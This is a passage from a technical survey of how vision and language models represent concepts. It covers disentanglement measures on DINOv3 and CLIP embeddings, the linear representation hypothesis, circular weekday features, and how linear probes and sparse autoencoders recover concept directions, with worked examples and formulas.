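On DINOv3-B, whose embeddings have 768 entries, the forward R² was 0.88, which researchers would normally take as clear evidence that the model represents position. The reverse R² was only 0.18. In the underwater style it was 0.21, which was 0.35 of the ceiling of 0.61. The same network with random weights had a reverse R² of 0.02 and reached 0.05 of the ceiling.

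The random network's forward R² depended heavily on how the researchers set the probe's penalty on large weights. It was 0.33 when every probe had the same penalty and 0.66 when they chose the penalty separately for each network. Random embeddings vary much less than pretrained ones, so their probes need larger weights and the same penalty restricts them more. With separately chosen penalties, the pretrained model's forward R² rose only to 0.91. The reverse R² hardly changed.

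The next table compares six models with versions that have random weights. It uses probes with a separately chosen penalty and averages the results over the two styles. DINOv3 comes in small, base and large sizes. DeiT was trained to classify labelled photographs. The last column shows the correlation between the true positions and those predicted by a probe trained on the other style.

| Model (pretrained / random) | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
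|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3-B | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT-B | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
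| CLIP-B | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Pretraining raised the reverse R² and the spectral concentration of every model severalfold. In the pretrained DINOv3-B, the 17 largest principal components contained 90% of the variance that the positions could predict, compared with the largest 55 to 59 in versions with random weights. Pretraining therefore moves position towards the main directions of the embedding, but most of the variation in those directions still comes from something other than position.

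Position was decoded more accurately from the larger DINOv3 models but explained a smaller share of their variance. From the small model to the large one, forward R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. Larger models may represent more about each picture, which would leave a smaller share for any fixed list of factors. The trend comes from three models and one set of drawings, and most of the gain in decoding occurred between the small and base models. Still, it suggests that higher probe accuracy does not necessarily mean a model is more organised around the probed factors.

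Kutluozen and colleagues regard the transfer results as the strongest sign that models learn position itself during pretraining. With DINOv3-B embeddings averaged over image patches, the correlation was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. The random network's correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.23, so pretraining's advantage was about 0.4 in both cases. But the directions transferred only partly. With the model's usual embedding, and after the predictions were rescaled for the new style, the probe explained 16% of the variance in position when transferred one way between styles and 31% the other way. CLIP's advantage over its random version almost disappeared in this test.

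The two-factor simulation suggests why pretrained models don't separate the factors more fully. All the networks trained to output the factors decoded them perfectly, but the reverse R² was 0.99 with a strong penalty on large weights and 0.78 without one. If a factor has little variance in the embedding, reading it out requires large weights, so the penalty leads training to increase that variance. DINOv3 isn't trained to output these particular positions, and its training has no obvious equivalent of this pressure. Representing many things besides position is also useful for a general-purpose model.

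### Photographs and simpler pictures

The pattern was similar on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as whether the person is smiling. DINOv3 and CLIP embeddings reached 0.28 to 0.36 of their ceilings, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for random networks. Their spectral concentration was 0.15 to 0.17, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for random networks. The labels cover only some of the factors, and linear probes predicted them with a forward R² of about 0.4, much lower than for the positions in SVG-World.

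Results on three standard disentanglement datasets depended on the model and the images. Each image in the third dataset, 3D Shapes, shows a single rendered object in a plain room.

| Pictures | Model (pretrained / random) | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DINOv3-B | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| dSprites | CLIP-B | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.20 |
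| 3D Shapes | DINOv3-B | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| 3D Shapes | CLIP-B | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.25 / 0.91 |
| MPI3D | DINOv3-B | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| MPI3D | CLIP-B | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.41 / 0.09 |

In several cases the random network had a much higher reverse R² than the trained one, probably because the images are so simple. In 3D Shapes, a few factors such as colour account for most of the differences between pixels, and the raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84, compared with 0.17 in SVG-World. A random network that stays close to its input can therefore score highly, so a high reverse R² does not show that training put the listed factors in an embedding. A low score does still show that those factors do not dominate the embedding.

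The outcome can also depend on how a factor is encoded. A hue or an angle can be encoded as a single number, or as a sine and cosine, which join the two ends of the scale. For DINOv3 on 3D Shapes, pretraining lowered the reverse R² by 0.56 with sines and cosines but raised it by 0.08 with single numbers. In four of the six comparisons, the direction of the difference was the same under all three encodings tested. Reverse predictivity thus measures how a model relates to one particular description of the factors, and is a poor general ranking of models.

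### Why the two studies are compatible

The additive structure in the first study is compatible with the small shares in the second because the two studies measure different parts of the embedding. Uselis and colleagues keep only the subspace that their probes use and weight every direction in it equally. Kutluozen and colleagues compute reverse predictivity on the whole embedding and leave each direction with its original variance. In the example with 12 exact factors and 756 unrelated entries, the probes would use only the 12 relevant entries, so the additive R² would be 1, while the reverse R² would still be below 0.02.

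The two measures also differ in the shapes they allow a factor to take. The averaging method learns a separate vector for each value, so ten positions can lie along any curve and still fit the sum perfectly. Reverse predictivity treats position as a number and counts only movement along a straight line. An orientation that follows a curve, as in the dSprites results, can therefore score well with the averaging method and poorly on reverse predictivity.

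A small share of variance need not prevent generalisation to new combinations. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on half of the combinations of two factors in 3D Shapes and tested them on the other half. The R² for pretrained DINOv3 was 0.95, almost as high as on a random split. But the random network reached 0.96, so a test on pictures this simple is weak evidence of what pretraining contributes.

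Kutluozen and colleagues point out that their variance-based measures give little weight to a factor that is rarely active or has low variance, even if it is important to the model. They suggest that transfer tests or a sparse autoencoder would detect such factors better. Superposition can also prevent ordinary linear probes from detecting factors.

Scenes with several similar objects are also difficult. In an earlier set of cartoon faces, a linear probe on DINOv3 recovered the size, position and shape of a single face's parts with correlations of at least 0.98. With two faces placed anywhere in the picture, R² stayed below about 0.45 for every factor. The task now required matching the eyes and mouth to the right face, which a single linear readout could not do reliably. SVG-World largely avoids this problem because each person and animal stays in a separate lane. The datasets used for the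 additive results mostly show one object at a time, so they don't test it either.

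## How far language models separate known concepts

Researchers who study vision models can use a program to render the same scene with only an object's position changed. No such program produces ordinary text, so researchers who study language models look for words or sentences that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen". They then check whether the same change always moves the model's vectors in the same direction, and whether it affects how the model represents other concepts.

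### Concepts as pairs of words

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that language models represent concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They treat a concept as a variable with two values that depends on the text so far and influences the next word. For example, changing male to female turns "king" into "queen" and "actor" into "actress". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Sex and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot change from English into both French and Russian at once.

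The definitions apply to the last step of the model, where the probability of word y after text x is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). If the next word must be either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are

f(x) · (g(queen) − g(king)).

If this difference points the same way for every male–female pair, the shared direction r can be used to read the concept from any final activation. Adding a steering direction s to the activation should raise the log-odds for its target concept without changing those of any separable concept. This requires s · r > 0 for the target concept's reading direction r and s · r′ = 0 for the reading direction r′ of every separable concept.

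The vectors for the mixed code of position and colour meet these conditions. The vector that changes only position, (2, 1), has a dot product of 1 with the reading vector for position, (1, −1), and 0 with the reading vector for colour, (−1, 2).

The dot product of the two reading vectors is −3, so they are not perpendicular even though position and colour vary freely. Next-word training does not prevent this because, at best, it determines activations only up to an invertible linear map. Park and colleagues therefore look for another inner product, r · Mr′, under which separable concepts are perpendicular. They call it the causal inner product and prove that the matrix M turns each reading direction into the steering direction for the same concept.

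Finding M directly would require knowing the reading directions of as many concepts as the activation has dimensions. Park and colleagues instead assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a randomly chosen word is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption, one suitable M is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. If the word vectors in the example vary equally and independently along (1, −1) and (−1, 2), their covariance matrix has rows (2, −3) and (−3, 5), and M has rows (5, 3) and (3, 2). Multiplying M by the two reading vectors gives (2, 1) and (1, 1), the vectors that change only position and only colour, respectively.

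The assumption still leaves one free scale per dimension, which Park and colleagues set to 1. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

### The test on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the idea on Meta's LLaMA-2-7B model, whose activations have 4,096 entries. Of the 27 concepts they used, 22 came from an existing collection of word analogies, four were pairs of languages, and one contrasted common words with rarer synonyms. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs.

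For each concept, researchers left out one pair of words, averaged the differences between the word vectors in the other pairs, and measured how well the missing pair's difference lined up with that average. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the left-out pairs lined up much better than random pairs of words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts, such as "bus" and "seats".

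The French-to-Spanish direction, which was derived only from pairs of words, also separated French from Spanish passages in Wikipedia, while the male-to-female direction did not. After the prompt "Long live the", adding the male-to-female steering vector made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". Over 15 similar prompts, the same vector raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but barely changed the probability of "King" relative to "king".

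That last result adds less than it seems to, because log-odds at the final layer are a linear function of the activation. Steering a concept therefore changes the log-odds between "King" and "king" by the causal inner product of that concept with the pair's difference, which has to be small when the two are nearly perpendicular. Steering at an earlier layer would be a harder test, because the rest of the network would process the change, but the theory does not cover those layers.

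Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. The main exceptions were related concepts, such as different verb endings or different pairs of languages. The ordinary dot product showed a similar pattern in LLaMA-2, but in Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, only the causal inner product showed it.

### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no opposite. No word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal, the way "queen" differs from "king" only in gender. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to such concepts. Adding an "animal" vector to an activation should make animal words more likely without favouring cats over dogs. The vector must therefore have the same dot product with every animal word, and a dot product of zero with every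 other word. This also gives the vector a natural length, so concepts can be added and subtracted. A category with several values then forms a shape with one corner per value, so mammal, bird, reptile and fish form a tetrahedron.

Hierarchies do not fit the usual definition of a factor of variation, because "kind of bird" has no value when the text is about a plant. The theory represents them by the angles between concept vectors. Moving towards "animal" should not change the relative odds of "bird" and "mammal", so the "animal" vector has to be perpendicular to the difference between the "bird" and "mammal" vectors.

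The test used 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. The researchers estimated a vector for each category from some of its words, then projected other words onto it. Members of the category should score 1 and non-members 0. For the noun categories in Gemma-2B, members left out of the estimate scored near 1 on average and random words near 0. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the word vectors. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

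The evidence for perpendicular directions is weaker. A LessWrong post criticising both papers, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, points out that the causal inner product rescales the word vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, which already pushes them towards being perpendicular. In an extreme case with six words and six dimensions, all six vectors can become exactly perpendicular, with length 1. If we then group words a, b and c into an arbitrary category, its vector is their average, (a + b + c)/3, whose dot product with a and squared length are both 1/3. The category vector is therefore perpendicular to the difference between a and the category vector, as the theory predicts for a real hierarchy, even though the category is arbitrary.

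Real vocabularies have many more words than dimensions, but directions can still be nearly perpendicular by chance. In the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The critique reports the same perpendicular patterns for categories of random objects and for untrained word vectors. It also finds that words for joy are spread around zero on the "sadness" axis, although one might expect them to be negative.

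None of this explains why a bird word left out of the estimate has a projection near 1 on the "bird" vector, or why the left-out pairs in LLaMA-2 line up. Those results are good evidence that many concepts each have a shared direction at the model's output. Angles that differ from 90 degrees are also more informative than right angles. In a 2025 talk on the same work, Choe, Veitch and colleagues showed that the cosines between category vectors follow distances in WordNet, and compared them with a shuffled control.

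### Why next-word training produces these patterns

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) trace the shared directions to the next-word loss and gradient descent. They use a simplified model of language in which hidden binary variables determine the words. When a text could continue with either "king" or "queen", g(queen) − g(king) acts during training as the weights of a classifier that sorts contexts into male and female. g(actress) − g(actor) has to sort contexts by the same variable. Gradient descent moves such classifiers towards the widest-margin boundary, as in the theorem by Uselis and colleagues. The differences therefore tend to become parallel.

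In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) look for the cause in the text itself, observing that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often. For example, a table of how strongly the words for flowers, trees, birds and fish co-occur might contain 1 for each word with itself, 0.5 for two plants or two animals, and 0.1 for a plant with an animal. Older methods such as word2vec build word vectors from the main patterns, or eigenvectors, of such a table. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates plants from animals, has eigenvalue 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. The pattern (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates flowers from trees, has eigenvalue 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The broad division therefore accounts for more of the variation than the finer one.

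Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for larger regular trees whenever co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance, and they find it in word2vec and in the output vectors of Gemma-2B. A language model could therefore acquire a hierarchical geometry without any special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart also describe related theories under which attributes with distinct values, such as sex, should produce parallel differences, and continuous attributes should produce circles, as with the season of a month, or maps, as with the latitude of a city.

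### The days of the week

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one dimension, such as circles. They call a feature truly multi-dimensional if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or never active together. They grouped similar directions in SAE dictionaries and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In three of 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the activations for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

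An ideal weekday circle needs two coordinates for each day, so a line cannot represent it. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day k has the coordinates cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7).

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
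| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first coordinate has the same value for Tuesday and Sunday. The second has a different value for each day but puts Thursday between Monday and Tuesday. Numbering the days from 0 to 6 puts the neighbouring days Sunday and Monday at opposite ends.

No other single number would solve the problem. Suppose that moving one day later always turned a number n into an + b. Seven such steps must return every day to where it started, which is possible only if a = 1 and b = 0, and then the number never changes. With two coordinates, the step is a rotation by 51.4 degrees:

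(x, y) → (0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y).

If the days of the week are represented as evenly spaced points on a unit circle, rotating the circle by one seventh of a turn takes Monday to Tuesday and Sunday back to Monday. A linear probe can still pick out any single day. Monday's vector has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.62 with Tuesday and Sunday, and less with the other days, so a probe that uses this vector with a threshold of 0.8 picks out only Monday. But the seven days share two dimensions, which the definition of disentanglement by Higgins and colleagues allows.

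Engels and colleagues then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday problems correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar problems about months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. The researchers then replaced the point on the circle with the point for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that other day. The circle therefore carries enough information for the task. But because they averaged out everything else, the experiment does not show that the day can change independently of other concepts.

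A model that represents concepts in a circle may still be unable to calculate with them. GPT-2 arranges the weekdays in a circle but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday arithmetic problems.

### Between the days

A circle is continuous, so a point between Monday and Tuesday might stand for late Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved activations slightly towards the next day. In 2026, Wurgaft and colleagues reported that a model's output changed smoothly as they moved an activation around a weekday circle.

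Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this interpretation, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the circle is closer to seven separate states. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the weekday's activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as the clock times did.

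Most of the information about time of day lay along a direction 88 degrees from the plane of the circle. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moves of the same size along a time-of-day direction outside the plane changed it by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 hours the other. Day and hour are therefore nearly separate factors in this model, which they would not be if the model represented the hour as a position between two days.

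Sentences that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", moved activations towards the centre of the circle instead of around it, so they did not fill the gaps between days either. When a sentence gave two days equal weight, activations were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when it indicated only one.

In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday were widely scattered. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues took excerpts that ended in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. The preceding text shifted the activations for all seven days by roughly the same vector. Subtracting this shift reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. The activation was therefore approximately a vector for the context plus a vector for the day, the same kind of sum that Uselis and colleagues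 measured in image embeddings.

The smooth changes that Wurgaft and colleagues saw seem to depend on where they intervened. They changed activations near the output. Changes at the second layer instead produced steps, with little effect near each day and a large effect between days. Part of this stepped pattern comes from the model's scores for the names of the days, but a weaker version remained after the researchers removed those scores. The days of the week are discrete, so the result may not extend to continuous quantities such as colour.

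Counts and positions may be better candidates for continuous curves. Engels and colleagues mention a 2023 finding that GPT-2's vectors for word positions form a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark reported helices for numbers in larger models in 2025. A helix combines a straight axis with a circle. If the helix turns once every ten numbers, 23 and 33 have the same angle but different heights, so the angle gives the last digit and the height gives the size. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a curved representation of counts. A smooth curve through the whole numbers does not by itself show that the points between them have any meaning.

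A model might not use the curves in its representations to calculate. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, which found that Llama solves problems about cyclic concepts by ordinary base-10 addition.

### Small transformers with known hidden processes

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences whose factors they had chosen. Five hidden processes ran in parallel. At each step, three of them each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. A program merged the five symbols into one of 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens. The transformer received only the token's number, with no indication that it stood for five symbols.

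Predicting the next token requires a belief about the current state of each process. If the processes are independent, these separate beliefs determine the probability of every combination of states. For example, if two simpler processes can each be in state A or B, and their chances of being in A are 0.8 and 0.3, then AA, AB, BA and BB have probabilities 0.24, 0.56, 0.06 and 0.14. In the experiment, each of the five processes has three states, so a belief about one process takes two numbers, and five separate beliefs need 10 dimensions. A general belief about all combinations of states would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions.

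The transformer learned the smaller version, which keeps the beliefs separate. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to cover 95% of the variance in the model's activations. After training, it took 11, compared with predictions of 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for a combined one. The main model had only 120 dimensions, too few for the combined belief, but models with 480 gave similar results.

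The processes also had their own subspaces. When the researchers varied one process at a time, the dimensions for the five processes added up to 14. All five together occupied 12, so the subspaces overlapped only a little. The separation was already present in the vectors for individual tokens, before the first layer.

When the processes depend on each other, the result varies with the kind of dependence. In one experiment, the processes formed a chain, and the symbols of earlier processes influenced each later one. The token reveals those symbols, so the belief about each process can still be updated separately once the token is known, and the transformer again learned separate parts.

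In another experiment, the program sometimes replaced a token with a random one, without any sign that it had done so. With this noise, separate beliefs about the two simple processes no longer hold all the information needed for the best prediction. Suppose a genuine token would raise the chance of state A to 0.9 for each process, a random one would leave both at 0.5, and the two cases are equally likely. The chance that both processes are in state A is then (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. Each process alone has a 0.7 chance of being in state A, and multiplying those chances gives only 0.49.

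With 20% of tokens replaced, the transformer's representation stayed close to the one that keeps the factors separate throughout training. With more noise, it first shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred updates and later expanded, which improved the model's predictions. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in bias toward separate factors. It could also reflect a more general tendency to learn a few dimensions first, since the separate representation has fewer dimensions. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs, two older designs that read one token at a time, showed the effect less consistently, and in wider versions the variance spread over more dimensions.

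These networks are the clearest case of separation in a model trained only to predict the next token, but their task makes separation unusually easy. When the processes are independent, the log-probability of a token is the sum of one term per process, and the output layer can produce that sum directly from separate subspaces. Shai and colleagues think the pressure to separate factors is even greater in larger models, because representing beliefs about all the factors jointly would soon take more dimensions than the models have. Natural text, though, comes from an unknown number of processes, and few of them are likely to be independent once the words are known.

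## How linear probes and sparse autoencoders find directions

The studies of vision and language models found directions in several ways, from averaging the embeddings of labelled pictures to grouping sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. A direction's meaning depends on how it was found. A linear probe returns one direction for a labelled property, while an SAE returns thousands of directions that people must then interpret.

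### Directions from labelled examples

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a language model represents tense. The researcher collects sentences, labels each one t = 1 for past or t = 0 for present, and records the activation h at a chosen layer and token. A logistic probe turns h into a probability,

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

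−(1/n) Σ [t log P + (1 − t) log(1 − P)] + λ‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over the n sentences. The first term is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second discourages large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights and only hundreds of sentences could otherwise fit accidents of the training set. The result is a direction w and a threshold. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, took h from the last token, when the model has processed the whole text, and chose λ by trying ten values on data they had set aside.

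A simpler method subtracts the average activation of the present-tense sentences from that of the past-tense ones. This difference-of-means direction needs the same labels, but there is no loss to minimise and no penalty to set. To classify a new sentence, the researcher projects its activation onto the direction and checks which side of the midpoint between the two averages it falls on.

A difference of means and a logistic probe can give different directions for the same property. For example, in the mixed code h₁ = 2p + c and h₂ = p + c, position p and colour c are each 0 or 1. The red pictures (c = 1) have an average code of (2, 1.5) and the blue ones (1, 0.5), so the difference of means for colour is (1, 1). A logistic probe without a penalty converges to the direction (−1, 2).

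| Picture | Code | Projection on (1, 1) | Projection on (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, blue | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Right, blue | (2, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| Left, red | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Right, red | (3, 2) | 5 | 1 |

The midpoint for the difference of means is 2.5, which misclassifies the blue object on the right and the red object on the left. The probe classifies all four pictures correctly because its weights cancel the effect of position. The probe finds only the vector that reads colour, (−1, 2), and the difference of means finds only the vector that changes it, (1, 1).

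The difference of means isolates color only if red and blue objects are on the right equally often. If 75% of the red objects but 25% of the blue ones were on the right, the difference of means would be (1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 1) = (2, 1.5), and adding it would change the object's represented position as well as its color.

### Control tasks

A probe can be accurate even if the model has not represented the property. For example, if an activation identifies the current word, a part-of-speech probe can memorize which words are nouns, since a word like "cat" is nearly always one. Testing on new sentences does not reveal this, because they reuse the same words.

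Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect such memorisation. The experimenter gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, keeps that label fixed across all training and test sentences, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on the control, while another scores 96% and 70%. The second probe is slightly less accurate, but its result is much better evidence that the activations represent parts of speech.

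A linear probe with d weights and a constant can memorise any two-way labelling of d + 1 points, unless the points lie in a smaller subspace. A probe on activations with 4,096 entries could memorise arbitrary labels for about 4,000 words if each word always produced the same activation. In practice, a word's activation changes with its context, which makes memorising harder.

Control tasks, which test the probe, and the random networks in the vision studies, which test what the architecture provides without training, don't catch misleading clues in the data. Kantamneni and colleagues found such a clue in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A single SAE feature that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example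 above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A probe could also score well on this dataset without detecting anything about authorship.

### Directions without labels

An SAE learns from the activations that a model produces on ordinary text. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7 million of them for one set of dictionaries. For each activation, the encoder computes a list of feature strengths,

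c = ReLU(Wh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W works like a probe that nobody has given a label, and b sets its threshold. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds up the results:

ĥ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_m d_m.

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions together to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ |cᵢ|.

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. Cunningham and colleagues fixed the length of every direction at 1, because the SAE could otherwise lower the second term by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. They also used the same vectors for the encoder and the decoder. Later designs usually allow a feature to have one vector for detecting it and another for reconstruction.

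The penalty on strengths also makes the SAE underestimate them. Suppose an activation is exactly 3 times one feature's direction. The loss is then (3 − c)² + αc, which is lowest at c = 3 − α/2. With α = 1, the estimated strength is 2.5, and if the true strength were below 0.5, the estimate would be zero.

A Top-K SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K largest strengths. If the encoder produces 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6, ReLU keeps the first three numbers, while Top-K with K = 2 keeps the first two. But Top-K gives every activation the same number of features, however simple or complicated the text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a test with 128 known features in which the number of active features varied. Top-K recovered 98.4% of the features with K = 20 but only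 23.4% with K = 50. Another common design, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature.

Anyone training a sparse autoencoder has to choose the layer, the size of the dictionary and how sparse the code should be. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared seven designs with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 features, of which about 20 to 640 were active at a time. In the project's 2025 results, the design that did best on five of eight measures was slightly worse than others at reconstruction for a given sparsity.

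The trained features have no names, and the descriptions that language models write for them can be wrong. One feature in the experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues picked out Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

With labelled examples, a researcher can instead look for the feature whose average strength differs most between the two classes. If a classifier that uses only this feature does well, the dictionary has a single feature that tracks the property. This result comes closer to showing separation than a probe on the whole activation can, though the feature might also respond to other properties.

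### Encoded linearly but not readable linearly

Both methods assume that an activation is a sum of concept directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* writes this as h = z₁a₁ + … + z_m a_m, where zⱼ is the strength of concept j and aⱼ is its direction. A probe with weights bᵢ then gives

bᵢ · h = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other concepts. This sum is interference, and the probe is accurate only if it stays small. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* points out that bᵢ therefore has to be nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' directions, but those directions can be close to one another, as they are in the mixed code.

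With more concepts than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable. Suppose an activation has two entries, and three concepts add (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). If only one concept is active at a time, the activation's direction identifies the concept and its length gives the strength. But a linear probe that responds only to the third concept must give zero for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it gives zero for every activation. No linear probe can therefore isolate the third concept, even though it is encoded linearly and the activation determines it.

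Sparse recovery finds the few concepts whose directions add up to the activation. If at most k of m concepts are active at once, it needs on the order of k ln(m/k) dimensions. Linear probes that must work for every combination of k concepts need on the order of (k²/ln k) ln(m/k). Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, apply these formulas to a million concepts with 100 active:

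- Sparse recovery: 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920 dimensions.
- Linear recovery: (100²/ln 100) × ln(10,000) ≈ 20,000 dimensions.

A typical language model has activations with 4,096 entries, which would be enough for sparse recovery but not for linear recovery.

Both numbers leave out unknown constants, so they show how the requirements grow rather than where the limits are. The linear theorem also doesn't cover this example, because it requires the allowed error to exceed √5 · k^(3/2)/√m. That minimum is 2.2 here, although the strengths only range from −1 to 1. With an allowed error of 0.5, the theorem covers at most 36 active concepts, for which the same formula for dimensions gives about 3,700.

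The k² comes from the worst case, in which all k active concepts shift a probe's reading the same way. Two random directions in d dimensions overlap by roughly 1/√d, so the total interference is about k/√d, and keeping it below a fixed level requires d to grow in proportion to k². In most combinations, some concepts raise the reading and others lower it. The total is then about √(k/d), so d needs to grow only in proportion to k.

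Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns this into a guarantee. With random directions and no noise, every reading is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

With its constants included, this formula gives about 15,300 dimensions for a million concepts with 100 active, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure. With the other values unchanged, an activation with 4,096 entries would be enough for 26 active concepts. The guarantee is conservative and assumes random directions, which a trained network need not use. Nobody knows how many concepts are active at once, and whether linear probes can read most of what a model encodes therefore depends largely on an unknown number.

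*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* also proves that giving each probe a threshold and an activation function such as ReLU hardly raises the number of concepts the probes can handle. This matters for SAEs because a standard SAE encoder consists of a linear map, a threshold and a ReLU.

### Sparse coding on new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether a more thorough search would do better than either method. Sparse coding uses a dictionary D, as an SAE does, but solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation:

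minimise ½‖h − Dc‖² + λ Σ |cᵢ| over c.

The algorithm starts with every strength at zero. It adjusts them all to reduce the reconstruction error, moves each one slightly towards zero, and sets the smallest to exactly zero. It repeats these steps a hundred times or more. An SAE encoder selects its features in a single step, but this algorithm can drop a feature it selected earlier if another reconstructs the activation better. When the dictionary is unknown, the algorithm alternates between finding the strengths and improving the directions.

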